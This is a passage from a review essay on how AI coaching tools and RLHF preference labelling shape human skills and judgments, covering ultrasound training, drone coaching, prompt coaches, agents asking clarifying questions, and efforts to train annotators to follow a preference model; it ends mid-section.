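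Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, ran the most direct test, randomly assigning 66 medical students to an hour of practice with an AI-equipped probe, a virtual-reality simulator or a human instructor. Every student then scanned a healthy volunteer on an ordinary machine, without AI or advice, and again three months later with no further training. Two raters who did not know how each student had trained gave the five views a combined score out of 25. A student passed if at least one rater thought the images were good enough to answer four basic clinical questions.

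| Group | Score, same day | Passed, same day | Score, three months | Passed, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-equipped probe | 13.4 | 50.0% | 13.2 | 19.0% |
| Simulator | 13.2 | 72.7% | 13.5 | 14.3% |
| Instructor | 15.8 | 81.8% | 14.9 | 36.4% |

Lau and colleagues conclude that AI training was "non-inferior" to an instructor, meaning that the data ruled out a deficit larger than five points, a margin they had chosen beforehand. That margin is generous on a 25-point scale, equivalent to a full grade on every view. The AI group's deficit on the first day was 2.4 points, more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in same-day pass rates was also statistically significant (p = 0.026). By three months the differences between groups were no longer significant, mainly because so few people in any group could still pass.

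The students who practised with AI learned less than those with a teacher, but that isn't quite the same as becoming dependent on the AI. Lau and colleagues did not test the AI group with the AI switched on, so we don't know how far their performance fell without it. The AI group didn't forget faster either, since its average score barely changed in three months. The study also had no group that practised alone on an ordinary machine, so we can't tell whether the AI held students back or only taught them less than a good instructor would. The equipment may also have contributed, because the instructor's students had trained on an older model from the same manufacturer as the test machine, while the AI group had to switch brands.

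The result from surgical training is more favourable. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees used a surgical robot to practise stitching wounds in kidney tissue, and some saw an expert's path displayed as a guide. The researchers switched the guide off for the first, fifth and tenth attempts. Both groups began with a technical score of 11.8. By the tenth attempt, the guided group had reached 20.9 and the unguided group 17.7, and the guided group was also faster. Lau and colleagues' trial lacked this comparison with a group that practised just as often without the aid. However, the surgical study covers only the training period, and skill might fade afterwards.

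People who already have a skill could lose it, which is a different danger from never acquiring it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of this among clinicians in just one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the software, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the groups may have differed. The study also measured how well doctors notice things on a screen, and manual skill may fade faster or more slowly.

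### A coach rewarded for what the learner can do alone

Guidance software for ultrasound aims at a good image now. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coach for drone racing a different objective, which they call the value of independence. It measures how well the learner would do from this moment on if the coach stopped helping:

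value of independence = expected sum of γᵏ · r(k), with the coach's help set to zero

Here r(k) is the learner's task reward k steps from now, which is higher when the learner flies well, and γ is a number just below one that makes later rewards count slightly less. A coach that steers the drone through every gate scores no higher on this measure unless the learner gets better at steering.

The coach helps by mixing the learner's commands with those of an expert program:

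executed command = λ · expert's command + (1 − λ) · learner's command

If the learner turns at 10 degrees a second where the expert would turn at 30, and λ is 0.5, the drone turns at 20. When λ is zero, the learner flies alone. The coach continually adjusts λ for each control separately, based on the drone's position and an estimate of the learner's skill. In practice, it gave novices more help than skilled pilots and changed the amount of help most sharply around the gates.

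Training such a coach takes far more flights than people could provide, so Wang and colleagues used simulated learners whose skill may rise after a success or a failure. They assumed that beginners gain most from successes and that skilled learners gain more from their mistakes, and they rewarded the coach for every rise in skill. A simulated learner can also lose skill after a success, which accounts for some of the harm of too much help, one of the effects the objective is meant to guard against. But the proof that raising skill also raises the value of independence assumes that skill never falls during an episode, so it doesn't cover this effect.

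Thirty-three people, mostly complete beginners, then flew a simulated drone. They flew two laps without help, practiced with help for about 40 minutes, and flew two more laps without it. During practice, 11 had the new coach, 11 had help that faded on a fixed schedule, and 11 had a copilot that made the smallest corrections needed to keep them flying safely.

| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
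|---|---|---|
| Value of independence | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Help fading on a schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Smallest corrections | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The p-values in the table come from comparing each group with its own earlier performance. The paper's abstract describes the new coach's advantage over the other two as significant, but the p-values for the direct comparisons ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. As with the muscle-gesture training that Bicer and colleagues tested, one group improved reliably on its own baseline, but the study did not establish that it improved more than the others. The differences are large enough to justify a bigger trial.

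No group practised without a coach, so some of the 27.9% may come from 40 minutes of flying rather than from the coaching. The final laps came straight after training, so they do not show what people retained. Even when people flew "alone", they controlled only roll and yaw, which amounts to steering, because Wang and colleagues had automated thrust and pitch to make the task learnable in one session.

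Designers could give ultrasound guidance software the same objective, which here would mean the best image the operator could get with the guidance off. That would suit practice on volunteers. With a real patient, letting a nurse fail in order to learn could lead to a missed diagnosis, so the software should give all the help it can. A hospital that wants to use the software for both training and patient care would need two modes. It would also need staff to scan volunteers regularly without guidance, to check whether they could manage if the software failed.

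### Whether a nudge wears off

A coach may also lose its effect while people are still using it. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed people doing two daily exercises, crunches and sitting against a wall for as long as they could. Before exercising, one group watched a video of a fitter person doing the exercise well, with the participant's own face added by AI. The control group received ordinary instructions. An initial one-week experiment with 28 people had also tried motivational messages in a clone of the participant's voice, but these brought no reliable benefit, and some listeners found them funny or distracting.

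The main study lasted four weeks and began with 31 people. He and colleagues measured each person's performance as a percentage change from their first day. In the final week, the video group was ahead of the control group by about 31 percentage points on the wall exercise and 28 on crunches. It built this lead early, but its faster improvement faded after about two weeks, and by the last week the two groups were improving at about the same rate. Interest and enjoyment also faded after peaking towards the end of the first week. One participant said he had lost interest because the videos were so repetitive.

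Only 15 people remained at the end. Dropout was similar in both groups, but the control participants who stayed had been more motivated at the start than those who left. That should have narrowed the video group's lead, so dropout probably doesn't explain it.

He and colleagues think people had internalised the fitter self in the video as their own standard, which kept them going after the novelty wore off. If so, they would no longer need the videos. But the videos continued every day until the end, and may still have worked as reminders even if people found them boring. Stopping the videos for half of the video group in a fifth week would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but only 15people were left in the whole study, so this would have required many more participants at the start.

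## Prompt coaches for programmers and students

Programmers who ask a language model for code describe what they want in a written prompt, and they often leave out things they would care about if they thought of them. Accenture, a consulting company, built a coach that teaches programmers to notice these gaps. *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coach works and reports a first test.

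### A question instead of a fix

The coach is an add-on for VS Code, a popular program for writing software. It first reads the code and any design notes and style guides, so that its advice can fit the project. When the developer submits a prompt, a language model scores it from 0 to 100 on each of eight dimensions, such as clarity and error handling, and gives a brief reason for each score. The coach then generates the code that the prompt would produce and looks for ways it could fail. The developer never sees this code, because a finished program would remove the reason to improve the prompt.

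Finally, the coach turns the weaknesses it has found into questions. If the previewed code would fail on an empty list, it might ask, "What should the function do if the input list is empty?" and offer three options: return a default value, raise an error, or skip the list silently. Software that rewrote the prompt would have to choose one itself, and the right choice depends on what the program is for. A program that averages exam marks should probably report an error if it receives no marks, but one that sends reminders can do nothing when none are due.

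The developer supplies the intended meaning, so the coach doesn't have to guess it. But many developers won't have decided how to handle empty lists before the coach asks, and the three options may influence their choice. The coach also tracks which dimensions each developer keeps neglecting and asks about those more often.

### What the developers' scores show

In the test, fifteen professional developers with an average of 9.6 years' experience wrote prompts for three programming tasks, with ten minutes for each. They then spent an hour working on those prompts with the coach. Afterwards they wrote prompts for three new tasks without the coach. Their average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7, and 13 of the 15 improved.

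| Dimension | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling | 52.6 | 68.7 | +16.1 |
| Constraints | 50.5 | 66.5 | +16.0 |
| Context | 56.6 | 69.9 | +13.3 |
| Testability | 59.3 | 69.2 | +9.9 |
| Output requirements | 70.1 | 77.9 | +7.8 |
| Specificity | 68.6 | 72.1 | +3.5 |
| Adaptability | 66.9 | 69.6 | +2.7 |
| Clarity | 79.9 | 79.7 | −0.2 |

About two thirds of the total gain came from the first three rows, where the developers started lowest. They wrote clearly but tended to leave out limits on the program and what it should do when something went wrong. They scored higher without the coach's help, so they had not simply come to depend on it. However, they did the new tasks straight after the lesson, and Mehra and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether the gains last.

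The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from having just practised on three similar prompts. Everyone also did the same set of three tasks before the lesson and the same new set of three afterwards, and the new set may have been easier to write good prompts for. Giving half the developers the two sets in reverse order would have controlled for this.

The developers also worked for the company that built the tool, which probably affected their opinions more than their scores. All 15 agreed that the coach had improved their prompt-writing, but some may have been reluctant to tell their employer's researchers otherwise.

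A more serious problem is that the developers' prompts were scored before and after coaching by GPT-4.1, the same OpenAI model that ran the coach and that the prompts were written for. The developers spent an hour learning the model's criteria, and it then scored their prompts on the same eight dimensions.

Two developers might both learn that error handling matters. One starts ending every prompt with "handle all edge cases", while the other works out that an empty list should return zero and writes that. Both might get a higher score for error handling, but the first developer's prompt still doesn't specify what to return for an empty list.

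The 13-point gain on context may partly reflect this kind of learning. A prompt scores well on context if it describes, for example, where the code will run, what other software it needs and what it will be used for. But the tasks were stand-alone exercises, so the developers had no real project to describe. Some may have named the version of Python they normally use, while others may have made up details because the coach had taught them to include some.

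Using one model throughout can also hide a misreading. Suppose a developer asks for customers "sorted by last order", meaning the date, and GPT-4.1 interprets it as the amount spent. The previewed code would sort by amount and run without errors, and the judge might well give the prompt the top score for clarity. The sketching coach had the same weakness when it took its label from the recogniser's guess. A judge built on a different model might interpret the phrase differently and expose the ambiguity.

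GPT-4.1 plausibly writes better code from prompts it rates highly. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the code does what the developer wanted, which Mehra and colleagues have not yet done. After writing each prompt, but before seeing any code, developers could write down what the program should do in ten cases, including some awkward ones such as an empty list. Asking them before they write the prompt might itself make them think of the awkward cases. The researchers could then give the model the prompts from before and after the lesson and count how many cases the code handles correctly.

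A comparison group could spend the hour with a printed list of the eight dimensions, which would show whether the coach's questions add anything beyond the list. Running the prompts through a newer model as well as GPT-4.1 would show whether the skill is still useful.

### Teaching students to ask for help

Two 2025 studies of students had people grade the prompts, which removes part of the problem with the judge. In the first, *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), 22 university students who had recently finished their first programming course learned to write prompts that ask a chatbot to tutor them instead of supplying the answer. A full prompt has six parts: the chatbot's role, the student's level, the problem, what the student is stuck on, a ban on giving the solution, and a teaching method, such as working through an example.

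The students practised for 30–40 minutes by helping fictional classmates, writing one part of the prompt at a time. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, checked each part, and after three failed attempts the software showed a sample answer that they could paste in. Before and after the lesson, they wrote three prompts without this help. All six parts of their prompts improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mark rose from 0 to 0.62 for stating the chatbot's role and from 0.25 to 0.82 for ruling out a direct solution.

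This study had no control group either, and the human graders marked the same six parts that the lesson had taught. Few people would tell a chatbot to "act as a tutor" unless someone had suggested it, so the rise from zero mostly shows that students remembered the list. Some students doubted that every item was useful, and one thought it redundant to tell the chatbot that they were a Python beginner.

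Students who had come for an answer also learned to ask for a lesson instead. That is a sensible aim for a university, but the student may not share it. Six of the 22 students expressed some reluctance to use such prompts in future, including one who was happy to get the answer and work backwards from it.

The second study, *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), had weaker results. Secondary-school students in East Asia wrote prompts for three imaginary situations, such as preparing for a geography quiz. After each prompt, they saw the chatbot's answer and could ask GPT-4o to grade what they had written. Researchers also graded the prompts by hand. Of the four qualities they marked in all three exercises, only the use of background improved, with the share of prompts that gave any rising from 4% to 11%. The students averaged 4.4 on a six-question multiple-choice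 test both before and after, although their confidence in using AI to learn rose by about 10%.

The university students may have done better because they were older, or because the software took them through each part separately. The school's grading rules also conflicted. Students were supposed to give background and be concise, but GPT-4o sometimes marked prompts down as wordy for including background. Neither study measured whether students learned more biology or programming by using the new prompts.

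GPT-4o also misread what some of the school students wanted. Its judgements matched the researchers' 98% of the time on whether a prompt was on topic, but only 85% of the time on whether it had a clear purpose. It rejected "I want to know about DNA" as too vague, though the researchers thought this was enough for a beginner. A university student complained that the software had rejected a good answer over a minor difference in wording. Students who get such feedback may learn to write for the grader, as job applicants may if they know an AI will assess them.

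Testing an AI judge on experts' prompts can make it look more reliable than it will be with learners. *Use Me Wisely* (Ognibene, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4, now an old model, could identify 17 features of prompts, such as whether the writer had given the chatbot a role. It was right 76% of the time on high-quality sample prompts, but 69% of the time on learners' prompts. When judging whether a learner's prompt contained exactly one goal, it was right only 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Current models may do much better, but a developer would still need to check them on prompts written by learners.

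### Coaches that don't check what the learner means

In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied how often human and AI coaches ask for clarification when they are unsure what a student means. They recorded 72 sessions in which experts taught novices to use software such as Excel and the 3D graphics program Blender. Ten other learners then did the same kinds of task with a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, which received images of their screens.

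Requests for information made up 7% of the human coaches' utterances and 2% of the AI coach's, while instructions made up 37% and 63%. Learners with the AI coach had to volunteer more information about what they were doing, and one found that it would not move on until they said "I'm done". Chen and colleagues counted 294 breakdowns in these sessions. In 122 of them the AI coach had misinterpreted the screen, and in 93 it repeated an instruction instead of finding out what was wrong. It told one learner to click a button that did not exist and kept repeating the instruction.

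Learners also attempted a similar task alone before and after each lesson. Those with a human coach completed 33% of the task before and 88% after, while those with the AI coach went from 13% to 45%. The comparison is imperfect because the AI-coached group started lower and human coaches could draw on the learner's screen. Learners tended to improve more when the coach diagnosed more errors, but this result pools both kinds of coach. Human coaches diagnosed more errors and also taught better, perhaps for other reasons.

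In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave six models a list of coaching methods that included asking the learner to clarify or reflect, but the models' behaviour barely changed. Prompt Coach may avoid this problem because it has a separate component for asking questions.

Even perfect prompts would prevent only some misunderstandings. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user left something out and the model then misinterpreted the request. In another 18.8%, the main cause was the user's vagueness alone. Better prompts might therefore have helped in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. Most of the remaining friction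 came from things the model could not do or had made up.

Friction often led to something useful, such as a clearer request, depending partly on how the user responded. Conversations ended productively 62% of the time when users corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing, and 67% of the time when they asked questions to find the misunderstanding. Rewording the request was productive less often. But people may reword a request because they can't tell what went wrong, so this doesn't prove that they would have done better with a correction.

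The percentages also depend on labels assigned by a model. For each type of label, Shao and colleagues compared the model's answers with their own on ten conversations from another collection. At first the model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time, and they revised its instructions until all ten matched. Because they tuned the instructions on those ten, the perfect score is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the other quarter of a million conversations.

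### Asking instead of guessing

A model can also ask for information it notices is missing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tested how much this helps an AI agent that fixes bugs. They removed information from real bug reports and let a second model ask questions before the agent started work. A fix counted as a success if it passed the software's own tests, a kind of measurement the Prompt Coach study lacked.

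| What the agent received | Questions asked | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report | 0 | 22.4% |
| Incomplete report and answers to GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Incomplete report and answers to a specially trained model's questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report | 0 | 41.6% |

Asking questions recovered most of the performance lost to missing information. The two models that asked questions did about equally well, differing by 1.2 percentage points, or three bugs out of 250. But the specially trained model needed 41% fewer questions. It asked more often about the error itself, for instance by requesting a screenshot, and error details seemed to matter more to success than any other kind of information. If some gaps matter more than others, Prompt Coach's plain average of eight scores puts too much weight on filling the less important ones.

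Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version that wasn't rewarded for asking questions a user could answer. It asked 2.5 questions per report, but the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. Most users can paste in an error message, but few know the order in which a program's internal components run.

In this experiment, GPT-5 played the user. It had the full report and fatigue did not affect its answers, so the results show how useful the answers were but not how much the questions would tire or interrupt people. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) summarises an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which prominent on-screen interruptions made programmers take longer to understand code. Programmers were also more stressed when interrupted while writing code than during other tasks. These interruptions were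 not questions from an AI system, which might be less disruptive if they were about the task at hand.

Tools that help people express themselves better can also take more effort to use without making people feel more productive. *Feedback by Design* (2026) tested a chatbot with added tools that helped users explain what was wrong with its answers. Their feedback improved, but they found the process more work and rated their own productivity about the same (3.65, against 3.63 with ordinary ChatGPT).

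Leaving aside the annoyance, a question saves time on average if:

chance of a wrong guess × time lost to a wrong guess > time taken to answer

If answering a clarifying question takes 30 seconds and a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 5% chance of guessing wrong. If a wrong guess wastes only one minute, the threshold rises to 50%.

Coding agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work, corrected it or reported a failure in about 46%. Many of those complaints must have concerned ordinary bugs that no question would have prevented, but complaints were so common that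 preventing even a small share of them could justify asking more often.

Agents may also ask less often when they most need to. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes tests in which the goal of an instruction became vaguer in four steps. Claude Code, running one of Anthropic's smaller models, asked a question in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs. According to the paper, the rate fell at the last step because a very vague goal gives the agent nothing concrete to ask about, so it guesses or puts the task off. Agents also didn't ask more when a mistake could do more damage, although *EVA-Bench* calls for voice agents to clear up ambiguity before doing anything irreversible. A fixed list like Prompt Coach's might help with very vague requests by giving the software something to ask about even when no particular gap stands out.

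Training can make agents ask more questions, but they also have to recognise when a request is already clear. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other agents that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed considerably in how often they were right overall. What agents ask also matters, and *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, deducts four points out of ten if a model's questions miss the most important gap.

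## Preference labels: teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

A prompt affects one task, but people also give developers input that shapes how a model behaves for everyone who uses it later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two examples of behaviour, such as two replies from a chatbot or two routes taken by a robot, and pick the better one. An algorithm uses many of these choices, called preference labels, to estimate a reward function, which awards points for good events and deducts them for bad ones. Developers then train the system to earn as many points as possible.

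This training changes the system but not the algorithm's assumption about how people choose. If people choose differently, developers can change the assumption or teach people to follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, since revised), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried teaching people.

### How choices become rewards

A label shows which route someone picked, but not how many points each event along the way was worth to them. To work backwards from labels to points, the algorithm needs a preference model, a formula for how people turn what they value into choices. The usual formula gives each option a score and compares the two:

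probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of two points gives 88% and a lead of four gives 98%, so the formula allows for mistakes but makes them less likely when the scores are further apart.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function and calculates how probable the formula makes each label that people actually gave. It then adjusts the guess to make those labels more probable, and repeats this thousands of times. The result depends on what the score measures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider three possibilities. In the definitions below, V is the highest total anyone could expect to earn from a given position onwards, and Q is the highest total they could expect after making a particular move from that position:

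partial return = sum of the points earned along the path

regret = sum, over all moves, of (V before the move − Q for the move)

change in expected return = partial return + V at the end − V at the start

Partial return counts only what happened on the path. Regret measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. Lower regret is better, so the formula uses negative regret as the score.

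Take a delivery game in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin gives 1 point and can be collected once, and reaching the goal gives 50 points and ends the game. The goal is five moves away, so the best possible total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Three moves away from the goal, two coins | Three moves towards the goal, no coins |
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
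| Best total still to come | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best final total | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

A is two points ahead by partial return, so the formula gives a 0.88 probability that people choose it. It is four points behind by regret, so the probability is 0.02.

Change in expected return gives the same prediction as regret here because nothing in the game depends on luck. When luck matters, the two can differ. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying $1,000. The ticket is worth $1 on average, so buying it carries a regret of $1 whether or not it wins. The change in expected return is a gain of $998 for the winner and a loss of $2 for everyone else. Someone who judges by change in expected return will therefore prefer the winner's decision to keeping the money, while someone who judges by regret will prefer keeping the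 money.

### How an honest answer is misread

Suppose a participant picks B because it gets the vehicle closer to the goal, but the algorithm assumes the choice was based on partial return. Even if the algorithm's estimates of the point values are all correct, the formula gives this choice a probability of only 0.12, so the algorithm will change them. Both paths contain three moves, and the only difference along the way is that A has two coins. If the algorithm can assign points only to moves, coins and the goal, it has to lower the value of a coin to make the choice more probable. Changing that value from +1 to −1 raises the probability to 0.88.

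The participant did not object to coins, but a vehicle trained on that reward function would avoid them even when a route with a coin was just as short as the alternative.

The algorithm can also make the opposite mistake. If someone picks A for the coins but the algorithm assumes regret, the choice looks reasonable only if the coins are worth the six extra moves to the goal. The algorithm would then tend to value a coin at more than three points, and the vehicle would go out of its way to collect coins.

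In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret formula and found that it predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than partial return did. One of their illustrations compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Partial return favours the first car because only the second loses points during the clip, though most people would presumably rather be in the second.

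Even so, developers have trained many successful systems while assuming partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. If people answer by regret and the algorithm can give every move in every position its own value, it learns roughly how much worse each move is than the best one. A vehicle that uses these values as if they were rewards still behaves well, because the best move in each position scores zero and every other move scores less.

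Estimation errors can spoil this. If the algorithm gives slightly positive values to both a move left and the move back, the vehicle can earn points forever by going back and forth. Assuming the wrong formula therefore does the most harm when the algorithm can describe events only coarsely, as in the coin example, or when estimation errors create such a loop.

### Three ways to change how people answer

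Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare short paths in a similar game, in which hitting a sheep lost the player 50 points and ended the round. Everyone first learned what each event was worth and practised driving. The researchers then tried three ways to bring people's answers closer to a chosen formula.

In the first experiment, people saw each path's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use the number. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then answered 50 questions without seeing the numbers. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage partial return, and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage regret.

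The second and third experiments each had a follow-up. In one, some people who had been trained on the delivery game judged paths in an unfamiliar space game with different point values. In the other, people answered reworded questions about a version of the delivery game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. The tunnels were added so that regret and change in expected return could differ.

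The table shows how often people chose the path that the target formula scores higher.

| Method | Target formula | People per group | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
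| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The shifts in the first five rows were statistically significant, as was the new question's effect on partial return. The other four were not.

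Showing people the number worked for both formulas, but it can't be used in practice because a developer who could calculate a path's true score wouldn't need to ask people about it. Training is more realistic. It worked for both formulas in the same game, but regret training had no effect on people's choices in the new game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. After the new game, people trained on regret reported more trouble focusing than people trained on partial return, and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had learned. But their average rating for difficulty focusing was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The control group's answers already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

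One of the reworded questions also had an unintended effect. In the game with tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move people towards change in expected return. It had no significant effect on that measure, but it made their answers fit the regret formula significantly better. The researchers had chosen their wording for the original question experiment by voting on which options seemed most likely to work. This result suggests that such guesses need testing against several formulas, not just the target.

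The small groups make all the results after the first experiment uncertain. In the training experiment, ten people in each group supplied about 500 labels, and the statistical tests treated each label as a separate observation. One person with an odd strategy could affect about 50 of those observations, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

The researchers also excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or chose a path that ended in a collision with a sheep. That removed 33 of the 60 people in the original question experiment. In the training experiment, it removed nine of 19 from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may also have taught people the game, so some of the improvement may have come from understanding the game rather than adopting a formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues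 think this effect was small, because the preferences of a group that simply understood the game better should have fitted both formulas best, and no group's did.

### Good labels that taught a poor reward function

Getting people to follow the formula is useful only if the algorithm then learns a better reward function. To check this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked out how a vehicle would drive under each learned reward function and counted how often it achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. Most of the interventions helped on this measure, though the researchers judged this from graphs rather than a statistical test.

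Training people to use partial return was the clearest failure. Their labels fitted the formula much better than the control group's did, but the reward functions learned from those labels often produced poor driving.

The delivery game above shows how this can happen. If the algorithm adds two points to the value of every move, A's partial return rises from −1 to 5 and B's from −3 to 3. A is still two points ahead, so the formula predicts the same choices, and collecting more labels that compare paths of equal length can't reveal the error. But driving around now earns a point per move, so the vehicle does best by never reaching the goal.

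Labels can expose the error if one path ends early, because the extra points then add up to different amounts on the two paths. Only 72 of the 500 pairs in the experiment were of this kind. The learned reward functions improved when the researchers added 50 more pairs in which one path reached the goal early, with artificial labels that followed the formula perfectly. The choice of pairs therefore caused at least part of the problem, and more training for the participants would not have fixed that part.

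The algorithm that assumed partial return also learned good reward functions from people who had been trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this may be the accidental success Knox and colleagues described, in which the algorithm learns how good each move is and wrongly treats that as the move's reward. If so, the algorithm learned more from labels that violated its assumption than from labels that fit it.

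### Whether only the expression of preferences changes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their method changes how people express their preferences but does not seek to change what they value. Their experiments can't test whether it changes people's own values, because the researchers supplied the point values for things such as coins and sheep and made sure participants had learned them.

This was a sensible design for comparing formulas, since the researchers could check every learned reward function against the true one. But it doesn't show what would happen to people judging something they already care about, such as how bluntly a chatbot should speak to someone who is grieving. After an hour of practice judging replies by their immediate effect, they might give different labels but keep the same opinion, or they might start to care less about later effects. To find out which, a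 researcher could measure their views before the training and again some weeks later, using questions unrelated to the labelling task.

When the trained groups labelled the 50 pairs, the question on screen was which path had "the highest score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score". A person could answer correctly by calculating the scores and still think the other path was better, so these labels did not state a preference in the ordinary sense.

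Some people apparently followed the rule they had learned without agreeing with it. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the partial-return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. This mildly supports the researchers' claim, since people could follow a rule without adopting it as their own view. But it also means the labels hid disagreement. This did no harm in the game because the researchers knew the true point values, whereas a developer trying to find out what people value would have no such check.

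Distinguishing a preference from its expression also assumes that people have a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often don't, and that many annotators (the people who supply labels) make up an answer on the spot from whatever cues the question provides. In two collections of labels, they found that inconsistent annotators' answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful.

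If annotators form their preferences while answering, the wording of the question helps create the preference it is supposed to measure. Developers have to word it somehow, so they can't avoid some influence. They can explain their choice, but according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give only partial reasons for such decisions, or none.

### People who know they are training an AI

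People may also change their answers without coaching, just because they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person.

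In the first experiment, about half of the 213 people analyzed knew that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected significantly more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. They may have done so out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would offer them more money later.

The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would play only against other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as those who expected to face the AI themselves. However, participants gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers, because they received only 5% of the money from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents at most, and only if the computer drew that round. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, which may have made them feel watched.

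An algorithm that took these choices at face value would misread them. It might learn that a person would rather have nothing than $3, when they would normally take the $3 and were rejecting it to train the AI. They may have wanted an AI that makes offers to learn this, but an AI that negotiates on their behalf could then turn down deals they would have accepted.

The changed behaviour can also outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five further studies in which they invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Those who had trained an AI the first time continued to behave as they had then. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a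 habit.

This is drift, although people were moving towards what they wanted the machine to learn rather than towards anything it rewarded. It also gives reason to doubt that training annotators would affect only their labels, because the people in the ultimatum game were not told how to choose and their behaviour still changed beyond the task. It is harder to say whether their idea of fairness changed too, since they could have kept the habit without changing their minds.

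People who train an AI don't seem to plan very carefully for their own benefit. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers, in some cases offers that they would make later. They rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would have paid them at once and taught the AI to accept low offers from them in future.

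### Guessing whether someone is teaching

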